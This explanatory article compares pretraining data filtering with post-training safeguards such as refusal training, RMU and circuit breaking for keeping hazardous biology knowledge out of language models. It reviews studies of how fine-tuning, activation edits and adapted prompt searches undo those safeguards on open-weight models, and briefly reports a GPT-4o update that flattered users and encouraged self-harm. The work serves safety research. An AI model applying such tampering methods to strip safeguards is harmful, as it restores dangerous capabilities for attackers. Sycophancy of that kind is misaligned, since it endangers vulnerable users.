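# Filtering Pretraining Data or Adding Safety Training Afterwards: Which Removes Hazards Durably?

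## What can be removed from a model, and at which stage

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Much of the training text comes from the web and includes material that developers would rather the model did not learn, such as laboratory methods for altering a virus and a lot of abusive language. A developer can change the text before the model learns from it, or train the model afterwards to refuse requests for this material or to forget it. The choice matters most when someone else obtains the weights and continues training them.

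### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. At each position in a corpus of trillions of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at position t is −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and training adjusts the weights to lower the sum of these losses over the corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not been trained in how to answer a request or when to decline one.

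At this stage, the developer can delete a document, which removes all of its terms from that sum. The developer can also keep the document and drop only the terms for particular tokens, as Rathi and Radford did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). A third option is to put a label in front of a passage, so that the model's predictions come to depend on the label. The developer makes all these decisions before the expensive training run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that developers may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long run, and may then have to retrain from scratch.

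The next stage is annealing, or midtraining, which the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) places between general pretraining and task-specific fine-tuning. The developer replaces the broad corpus with a smaller mix of better or more specialised text and lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The developers of the open model OLMo 2 restarted training on domain-specific mixtures and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) cites another example, Alibaba's Qwen3, which used a larger share of science, code and synthetic text late in training. Hazards may need to be filtered again at this stage, because a mix rich in scientific papers could bring back a subject that the developer had kept out of pretraining. In *Deep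 Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats from both the 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and the 50 billion of annealing data.

Post-training is everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces outputs and receives a reward for the desirable ones. This stage needs less computing power and more human labour, and developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, so mistakes are fairly easy to correct. The boundary between annealing and post-training has blurred, though. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) reports that Tencent's developers moved a substantial part of their instruction-following data into the earlier annealing stage, which used 300 billion tokens.

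### Four methods

Two of the methods are applied during pretraining. Data filtering removes selected documents or tokens from the corpus before the model learns from them. Developers usually select these with a keyword list or a small classifier. Conditional training keeps the undesired text but labels each segment by quality, so the model learns from both kinds of text and can tell them apart. When the model is in use, the developer supplies only the good label.

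The other two methods, refusal training and unlearning, work on a model that already exists. Refusal training uses examples or rewards to teach the model to decline harmful requests. It targets the model's responses, and its objective does not require the model to lose the underlying facts. Unlearning is meant to delete or scramble a chosen body of knowledge. Its objective typically has one part that disrupts the model's processing of the unwanted subject and another that preserves its processing of everything else.

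### Knowledge and propensity

A developer might want to remove either knowledge or a propensity from a model, and the two are easily confused. Knowledge consists of facts and procedures, such as which modification makes a given pathogen more infectious. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people, deceiving them, or complying with any request. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish the two by their origin. Knowledge in their sense is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, whereas a model can be toxic or compliant without any precise knowledge.

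Misuse usually requires a model that both knows the hazardous information and is willing to give it. EleutherAI led the pretraining for the biothreat experiment, and its *Deep Ignorance* post on that work points out that someone building a bomb would probably get little help from a model ignorant of the method, even if the model never refused a request. Refusal training leaves a model that may know the answer but tends not to give it, so the protection lasts only as long as that tendency does.

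Some hazardous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity draw on closely intertwined skills, and Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit one without harming the other. A model can also use knowledge that isn't in its weights, such as a scientific paper that a user pastes into the prompt.

### Behind an interface, or out in the world

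Whether a removal has to survive an attack on the weights depends on how the developer releases the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that receives text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input.

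With a closed model, training is only one of several defences. The developer can also screen inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues recall that in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned from outside evaluation that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and reverted to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the external filters, and people have published thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the steps a developer takes before release matter more because release is irreversible.

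Researchers have also broken safeguards on closed models through the fine-tuning interfaces that some developers offer customers. But these developers keep the weights, so they can at least inspect the training data that customers send in.

The urgency of the open-weight case depends on how good open models are. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To measure the lag, they took the strongest open model available on each day and found the most recent date when the state of the art was not yet significantly better. The average lag rose to six months when they required the open model's estimated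 score to be strictly higher than that of the model it was catching up with.

Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimated that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry later estimated, on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026, that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Even on the longer estimates, a developer worried about what a closed model can do today should expect a comparable downloadable model, probably within a year.

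### How researchers measure removal

Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The most common form is fine-tuning. In adversarial fine-tuning, an attacker trains the model on text about a removed subject to restore that knowledge. Benign fine-tuning, such as a company adapting the model to its own paperwork, may also weaken a safeguard accidentally.

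Tamper resistance is the amount of tampering needed to restore what a safeguard removed. To define full restoration, researchers train an unfiltered baseline, which is an otherwise identical model that learns from the whole corpus. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing, while the baseline might score 50%. Removal has worked if the safeguarded model scores near 25%, and its tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to raise that score to 50%.

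EleutherAI counts a safeguard as resistant if the score stays below the baseline after the attack. It reserves "robust" for a safeguard that would withstand any amount of good training data, and it does not expect filtering to achieve this. Casper and colleagues agree, holding that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Researchers therefore measure how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a safeguard. They report this in steps (each an adjustment of the weights on one batch of examples), tokens, computing power or effort, and results in one unit do not convert neatly into another.

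The forget domain is the subject a model should not know, and the retain domain is everything it should still know. A safeguard must remove the first and preserve the second, so one that makes a model forget virology along with the rest of biology has only half succeeded. For this reason, researchers look most closely at the retain subjects closest to the forget domain. Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain and measured the effect on biology, the nearest retain subject, with articles from other fields as a more distant check.

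Medicine is a proxy domain, a harmless or less harmful subject that stands in for a dangerous one. Rathi and Radford chose it because they could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable skill at anything truly dangerous, and a filter's effect cannot be measured on an ability that the unfiltered baseline also lacks. Proxies also let researchers publish more openly, since a collection of real weapons instructions, published with proof that models learn from it, would itself be a hazard. The biology questions in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment come from WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but not itself unsafe, so EleutherAI could be relatively transparent about its data and results.

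Experiments that use medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge give only indirect evidence about removing the hazardous knowledge itself. Medicine is a broad field with a large literature, while the knowledge a developer most wants to remove may be narrow, scattered and mixed with legitimate research. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise a fact, which is different from helping a person through months of laboratory work.

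### The argument for acting early

The case for intervening in pretraining instead of relying on later repairs has five premises:

1. Post-training suppresses knowledge without removing it.
2. A model that has never been shown a subject does not know it.
3. Teaching a model knowledge that it lacks costs more than re-exposing knowledge that a safeguard has suppressed.
4. That extra cost would hinder a real attacker.
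5. The benefit outweighs what the developer loses.

The first premise is a generalisation from experience. Fine-tuning has repeatedly undone refusal training and unlearning with little effort. O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023), that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain intact. This does not rule out a post-training method that goes deeper. Casper and colleagues think that using the existing algorithms for longer or earlier might help, but that there might also be fundamental limits to what post-training can remove.

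Premise 2 is less obvious than it sounds, because filters miss things and models can piece knowledge together from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English documents but picked up basic French from short stretches of French in a few of them. Developers therefore have to find out by experiment how much text they must remove to keep a model from learning a subject. Even a model with none of that knowledge in its weights could still get it from a paper in the prompt.

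Premise 3 is the easiest to test directly, by running the same attack on a filtered model and on one with a post-training safeguard and comparing how far each recovers. Even if the filtered model resists the attack for longer, Premise 4 can fail, because many times a trivial effort may still be trivial. O'Brien and colleagues grant that an attacker who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run more. They hope attackers will be held back by the difficulty of obtaining good training text about the dangerous subject. Casper and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same people, say it is unclear whether that difficulty is a meaningful obstacle.

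The last premise depends on the setting as much as on the method. The developer loses harmless text that the filter removes along with the hazardous text, answers that legitimate users would have wanted, and the ability to reverse the decision easily. Monitoring and screening already provide some protection for a closed model, so the protection that filtering adds has to justify these losses. The losses are easier to justify for an open-weight model, because an attacker can switch off most other safeguards.

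All five premises concern knowledge, and the argument may not extend to behaviour. The second and third premises are the most likely to fail there. Rudeness or a readiness to comply does not depend on a few specialised documents that a filter could find, and a model without such a habit might learn it from a handful of examples. A model may also need some familiarity with bad behaviour to recognise it and refrain from it.

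## How safety training is added afterwards, and how well it lasts

Premise 1, that post-training suppresses knowledge without removing it, covers several different methods. Refusal training changes the model's replies. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) and circuit breaking change its internal activations, while latent adversarial training and TAR expose the model to simulated tampering during training. These differences help explain how long each method's effects last.

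### Refusal training

A common form of refusal training uses pairs of replies to the same request, a refusal and an answer. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, built such pairs for hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They had GPT-4 write questions from technical documents, then marked one of 80 stock refusals as preferred and the correct answer as rejected. For harmless questions they reversed the preference, so the model would not learn to refuse everything.

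They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a request x with preferred reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻, its loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to departures from the starting model. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the answer less likely, whether or not the model still knows the answer.

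The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering only the first few. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training in the open models Gemma and Llama 2 acts mainly on these opening tokens. Once a reply has got past its opening, the training does little to prevent the rest. They also designed a fine-tuning loss that protects the early tokens. This could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights has no reason to use it.

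### Methods that change the activations

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a form of unlearning that acts inside the model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original, runs the same text through both models and compares their activations at one chosen layer. In RMU, the loss has two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over forget-domain text

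L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over retain-domain text

Here h(x) is the activation in the model being changed, h₀(x) is the activation in the frozen copy, u is a fixed random vector of length one, c sets how far to push along u, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Forget-domain activations move toward the same arbitrary point, while retain-domain activations stay where they were. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines RMU with this random vector, but one version of the WMDP paper calls the method CUT and derives the direction from prompts that address the model as a novice or as an expert.

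Because the forget-domain activations are bunched together, the later layers have little information to distinguish one hazardous question from another. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

In early tests on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, Li and colleagues used CUT to lower accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could barely recover the missing answers, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the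 knowledge was more than superficially hidden. In a small trial on the larger Yi-34B, an automated search for adversarial prompts got the original model to answer in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024, also keeps retain-domain activations close to their original values, but it uses no random target. It trains small add-on matrices at several layers so that each forget-domain activation becomes orthogonal to the original one, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, h·h₀ / (‖h‖‖h₀‖), is zero. O'Brien and colleagues describe the aim as erasing any linearly encoded information about the harmful text. They used circuit breaking as a baseline, with add-on matrices at six of the model's 32 layers.

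### Training against simulated tampering

In each step of latent adversarial training, the developer searches for a small disturbance to the model's activations that makes it produce the unwanted behaviour, then updates the weights so that the model behaves well despite the disturbance. O'Brien and colleagues combined this with circuit breaking and used four optimisation steps to find the disturbance for each training step.

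TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates an attack on the weights themselves. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would and measures how much of the unwanted capability comes back. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, while another term in the loss preserves general ability. In outline, training minimises

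E[ L_tamper( attack(θ) ) ] + λ · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, the average E runs over a set of simulated attacks, and λ sets the weight given to general ability. TAR's developers called it the first method to prove robust under the demanding tests they ran. Its obvious weakness is that the model prepares only for attacks resembling those in the set.

### The wrapper account

Jain and colleagues (2023) give a reason to expect all of these methods to be fragile. They fine-tuned models on tasks defined by explicit procedures and examined how the models had changed internally. They concluded that fine-tuning can hide a capability behind a "wrapper" without removing it, and that a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task revives it.

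If safety training also produces a wrapper, an attacker should be able to restore the knowledge with very little data, and that data should not need to contain the missing facts, because the attacker only has to remove the wrapper. The safeguard might also sit in a small fraction of the weights.

Łucki and colleagues found all of this in Zephyr-7B. They compared the public RMU version with two versions they trained themselves, one with DPO refusal training and one with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model against unwanted answers. They scored each model on the option it gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not hide an answer the model still ranked highest. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and the last column shows MMLU as a measure of side effects.

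| Safeguard | Before tampering | After 5 forget-domain examples | After 10 retain-domain examples | MMLU before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | – | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| DPO refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

After training on ten examples with none of the hazardous content, the RMU model had regained 92% of the accuracy it had lost, the refusal-trained model 80% and the NPO model 66%. Training on a thousand such examples restored all three completely. The paper calls these examples "unrelated", which is slightly overstated because the retain set includes subjects close to the forget domain, such as general biology. But ten examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to a test of 1,273 questions.

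The experiments that did not change the weights are even harder to explain as relearning. Łucki and colleagues altered activations while the model ran, which raised the RMU model's accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. They also traced each safeguard's effect to between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights, and disabling those weights raised accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

They also explained why RMU had looked so strong against adversarial prompts. The noise RMU adds disrupts the standard automated search for such prompts as well as the model's answers, so a failed search is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. An adapted search found prompts that raised RMU's accuracy to 53.9%. Those prompts did not fully repair the model, whose conversational answers were often wrong and overconfident.

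### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the model, but it cannot prove this alone, because nobody knows in advance how many examples the model would need to learn the facts from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem.

They began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should be the same, apart from random variation, whichever year is correct. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another.

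Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. The retraining could not have taught the model the test facts, so any accuracy it regained on them must have come from knowledge still in the weights.

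The researchers tested RMU on Llama 3 8B, along with a method that raises the loss on forget-domain text while lowering it on retain-domain text, and another that trains the model on incorrect answers. They limited the loss of accuracy on retained subjects to 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining brought every unlearned model back to at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model that had received the same retraining. Guessing inflates this ratio a little. If the original model scored 60% on a four-option test, a model that knew nothing would still reach a ratio of about 42%, though this is far below 88%.

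Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained subjects fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts. This is evidence against the objection that the unlearning was too weak because the developer also had to protect the model's other knowledge.

One of their results goes against a blanket version of Premise 1. They taught the model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. Retraining recovered the birthdays after RMU, but the ratio stayed below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that the fine-tuned facts were only a superficial addition, which would fit the wrapper account, although they tested only one such dataset. Post-training may be able to remove knowledge that was added by fine-tuning. Experiments on invented facts, a common way to test unlearning, can therefore make a method look more thorough than it would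 be on knowledge from pretraining.

If an attack recovers the knowledge, then it was hidden rather than removed, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the attack may have been too weak.

### The methods built to resist fine-tuning

RMU's developers did not design it to survive changes to the weights, so it is fairer to test methods that were designed to. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. By trying a wide enough range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

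TAR has fared little better. Łucki and colleagues report that it stops some fine-tuning attacks and has no effect on others. Qi and colleagues tested several such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), with fine-tuning runs of up to 1,000 steps, and warned against relying too much on them in their current state. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this study and a later comparison by Che and colleagues (2025) both found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was delicate and expensive to run.

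Che and colleagues ranked circuit breaking as the most tamper-resistant of the methods they compared. In an earlier version of their work, they covered eight techniques and found all of them vulnerable to some degree. Their fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, so a high ranking doesn't show that a method would resist a long attack. O'Brien and colleagues later found that circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, quickly lost its effect even under benign fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text.

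O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and estimated that existing techniques withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps at most. This limit is rough because the published attacks vary widely in batch size, data and settings. Some researchers also ran their attacks for longer than necessary, so the number of steps in a run can overstate how long a technique resisted.

### Work since 2024

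Later methods target the weaknesses that these attacks exposed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem that refusal training mostly affects a reply's opening tokens. Over the first 128 tokens, its staged training method suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This made the models harder to exploit by supplying the beginning of a harmful reply. The result is good evidence that refusal extends deeper into the reply, but supplying a few words is a much weaker attack than changing the weights.

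*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses the reversibility of RMU more directly. RMU makes much of its change along the principal directions of the activations, where they vary most, and the paper argues that later training easily reverses changes there. Its variant removes those directions from the activation before computing the forget loss, so the loss acts only on the minor directions. The theory gives a plausible reason for RMU's fragility and a way to reduce it, but the variant still needs to be tested with the kind of independent attack that undid RMU.

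Independent work has mostly been discouraging. A May 2026 paper states its conclusion in its title, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. Newer methods have probably made refusals deeper, but no independent test has yet shown a post-training safeguard that survives thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

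Researchers could measure tamper resistance better with *TamperTest*, a testing framework that tracks a model's behaviour throughout an attack, not only before and after, and condenses the result into one score comparable across models. A larger gap in the evidence is model size. Most of the experiments above used models with seven or eight billion parameters, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported no known rigorous study of how the number of steps an attack needs changes as models grow. Developers of large open models could supply some of this evidence, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that they were thoroughly evaluating what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

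### What post-training is still good for

Premise 1 is well supported for hazardous knowledge from pretraining, at least for the methods and model sizes researchers have attacked. It matters less for closed models, which Li and colleagues mainly had in mind when they proposed unlearning. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they worry that developers tend to overestimate how hard they have made it.

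These methods have advantages when a provider serves the model through an interface. They take little computation. Li and colleagues needed to update only three layers, which let them treat a model with 34 billion parameters, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes this family of methods as particularly efficient and scalable. The provider can revise the safeguard if it blocks too much or too little, and can apply unlearning again after a customer has fine-tuned the model. It can also serve the unlearned model to the public while giving approved virologists and security researchers the original.

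Most users never attack a model, and an RMU model that scores 30% on hazardous biology instead of 64% reveals much less to them, even if the facts remain in its weights. Circuit breaking can also limit a model's use of information it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a biology paper in the prompt, circuit breaking impaired the model's ability to answer questions from that abstract, which filtering the training data could not do. This protection also failed once they fine-tuned the model.

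## Removing hazardous documents before training

Premises 2 and 3 concern what a model fails to learn when a subject is missing from its training text, and how hard it is to teach the subject afterwards. Testing them properly requires pretraining several models from scratch, which few groups outside the large companies can afford. The fullest public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, published in August 2025. Anthropic published a related experiment the same month but did not try to undo the filtering.

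### Building the filter

O'Brien and colleagues began with two collections of biomedical papers that Li and colleagues had assembled for WMDP: a forget set of 24,453 papers on subjects related to biological threats, and a retain set of 66,360 papers on general biology. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract technical terms from the forget set and then check whether each term on its own indicated biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the forget set, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Some are specialised, such as "phlebovirus", the name of a group of viruses. Others, such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", also appear in plenty of harmless text.

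The filter flags any document that contains two or more of these terms. About 92% of pretraining documents and 91% of annealing documents passed this check. Looking up words takes little computation, so the researchers could screen more than 400 million documents, and the whole pipeline added less than 1% to training compute.

The blocklist flagged 98% of the labelled test documents that were in the forget domain. But only 58% of the documents it flagged belonged to that domain, and this fell to 44% when the test set also included ordinary web pages, so the blocklist catches about as much harmless text as hazardous text.

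A classifier can check the flagged documents again. The researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could also appear in a lecture transcript or an exam, so the researchers had another model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier scores each chunk of a document between 0 and 1, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The researchers set the threshold this low because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

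They compared two main versions of the filter:

| | Pretraining | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Blocklist alone removes 8.42% of documents | Blocklist alone removes 9.36% |
| Weak filter | Blocklist alone removes 8.42% of documents | Blocklist and classifier remove 4.96% |

Both versions filter the pretraining data in the same way and differ only in annealing, so their names can be misleading. For the weak filter, the researchers filled the gap in the annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text similar.

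Even with the classifier, the filter removed some text unrelated to biology. Random samples of text the weak filter removed from the annealing data include a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues think their false-positive rate is probably high and that a better classifier could lower it.

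### The models

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier open research model. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then on 50 billion annealing tokens, half of which were more web text and half a mix of instruction-following examples, Wikipedia and academic papers. Filtering left less text, so a little of it was repeated to reach the same total. Every other setting was the same, so differences between the models should come from the filter, apart from chance variation, which can't be measured with only one training run per filter.

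The unfiltered baseline scored 52.8% on WMDP-Bio, well below the 72.4% scored by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular open model of similar size. O'Brien and colleagues had added extra science to the annealing data so that the baseline would learn something worth removing, and they stopped once it passed 50%. The experiment therefore shows the effect of withholding fairly basic knowledge from a model that would not have learned much more.

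### A test that rewarded guessing

Random guessing on WMDP-Bio should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. When they gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. The unfiltered baseline scored no higher even with the questions. A high score on the original test could therefore come largely from cues in the answer options.

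They repaired the test in two ways. For the multiple-choice version, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, leaving 868. The baseline scored 73% on the removed questions but only 43% on the rest.

The other version is a cloze test, in which the model sees the question but not the options. The researchers calculate how likely the model would be to produce each of the four answers, and they adjust for length so that short answers have no advantage:

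score(a) = (1/|a|) · Σ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

Here a is a possible answer, aᵢ is its i-th token and |a| is its length. The answer with the highest score is taken as the model's choice. The model cannot compare the options, so it cannot pick the one that stands out. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make sense only with the options visible, such as those with "all of the above", and kept 1,076. The cloze test is harder, and the unfiltered baseline scored 36.3% on it.

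The filter might also have lowered scores by removing practice exam questions from the training data. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline and the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice exercises, which they had first screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points, leaving the gap between them at roughly ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered model's low score.

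These flaws also affect the results on RMU. Łucki and colleagues measured 29.9% on the original test, far below the 46% that anyone could score by picking the longest answer. A model that was not trained on the subject could still use such cues. A score near 25% on the original test therefore suggests that a method has gone beyond removing knowledge and disrupted the model's ability to handle the questions at all.

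### Scores before tampering

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking alone and circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training (LAT), both applied to the unfiltered baseline. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives the exact scores. Lower is better in the two WMDP-Bio columns, and higher in the others. The last column is an average over MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

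| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% | 43.61% | 54.11% |
| Circuit breaking with LAT | 27.42% | 24.44% | 42.73% | 56.43% |

Filtering did clearly worse than circuit breaking on the multiple-choice test, where the baseline scored about 18 points above chance. The weak filter removed half of that margin and the strong filter removed 42%, while circuit breaking removed 75%, or 87% with LAT. On the cloze test, the weak filter removed 84% of the baseline's margin over chance, and circuit breaking alone removed 64%. The strong filter and circuit breaking with LAT both brought the score down to chance, at 24.44%.

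Test-taking skill probably explains much of the difference between the multiple-choice and cloze results. A filtered model has not learned the biology, but it can still read the question normally and rule out options that look wrong. Circuit breaking disrupts the model whenever it processes the subject, which should impair its guessing as well as its recall. The baseline's results fit this explanation. Its multiple-choice score rose from 38.3% to 43.0% during annealing, which used data containing many multiple-choice exercises, while its cloze score barely changed.

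The cloze test is therefore the better measure of a model's knowledge, and Premise 2 does well on it. But the baseline was only 11 points above chance, so the test cannot distinguish no remaining knowledge from a little. Differences of a point or two also mean little, because sampling error alone is about 1.6 points on 868 questions. That is enough to explain why the strong filter appears to do slightly worse than the weak one on multiple choice.

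For one of the released models, the researchers used both the blocklist and the classifier throughout training and raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5. This filter took out only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents, but it removed 61% of the baseline's margin on the cloze test and 28% on multiple choice. Much of the knowledge apparently came from a small share of the documents, though the researchers had to cut far more text to remove the rest.

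The filters did little measurable damage to other abilities. The weak filter left the MMLU score unchanged, and the strong filter lowered it by 1.7 points. The weakly filtered model had a higher general average, but most of the gain came from one reading-comprehension test, LAMBADA. Scores on that test varied widely between models, and the baseline's score fell by 16 points after annealing, so the higher average is not good evidence that filtering helps.

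O'Brien and colleagues also tried to extract the knowledge with prompts alone. When they put 16 solved questions in the prompt, filtering held up better than no safeguard but worse than circuit breaking. However, filtering did better on average against an automated search for an adversarial opening to the prompt. Developers therefore have no clear reason to prefer filtering if attackers can only prompt the model, and the case for it depends on how well it resists attackers who can change the weights.

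### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

For the adversarial attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two passes through the WMDP forget set, a total of 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice training small add-on matrices. The text was close to ideal for an attacker because WMDP's writers had drawn their test questions from the same collection of papers.

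Every model's score rose during fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that circuit breaking failed after only a little fine-tuning, with scores returning to the baseline's level. The filtered models were still noticeably below the baseline at the end, and the researchers call them resistant in that sense.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the *Deep Ignorance* attack with ten earlier studies that tried to recover hazardous biology from models with at least a billion parameters. The longest of the earlier attacks ran for 3,000 steps on one example at a time. The *Deep Ignorance* attack processed 160,000 examples (steps multiplied by batch size), at least two and a half times as many as any of the others. But the researchers tested only one kind of attack with one set of training choices, and they acknowledge that a different one might do better.

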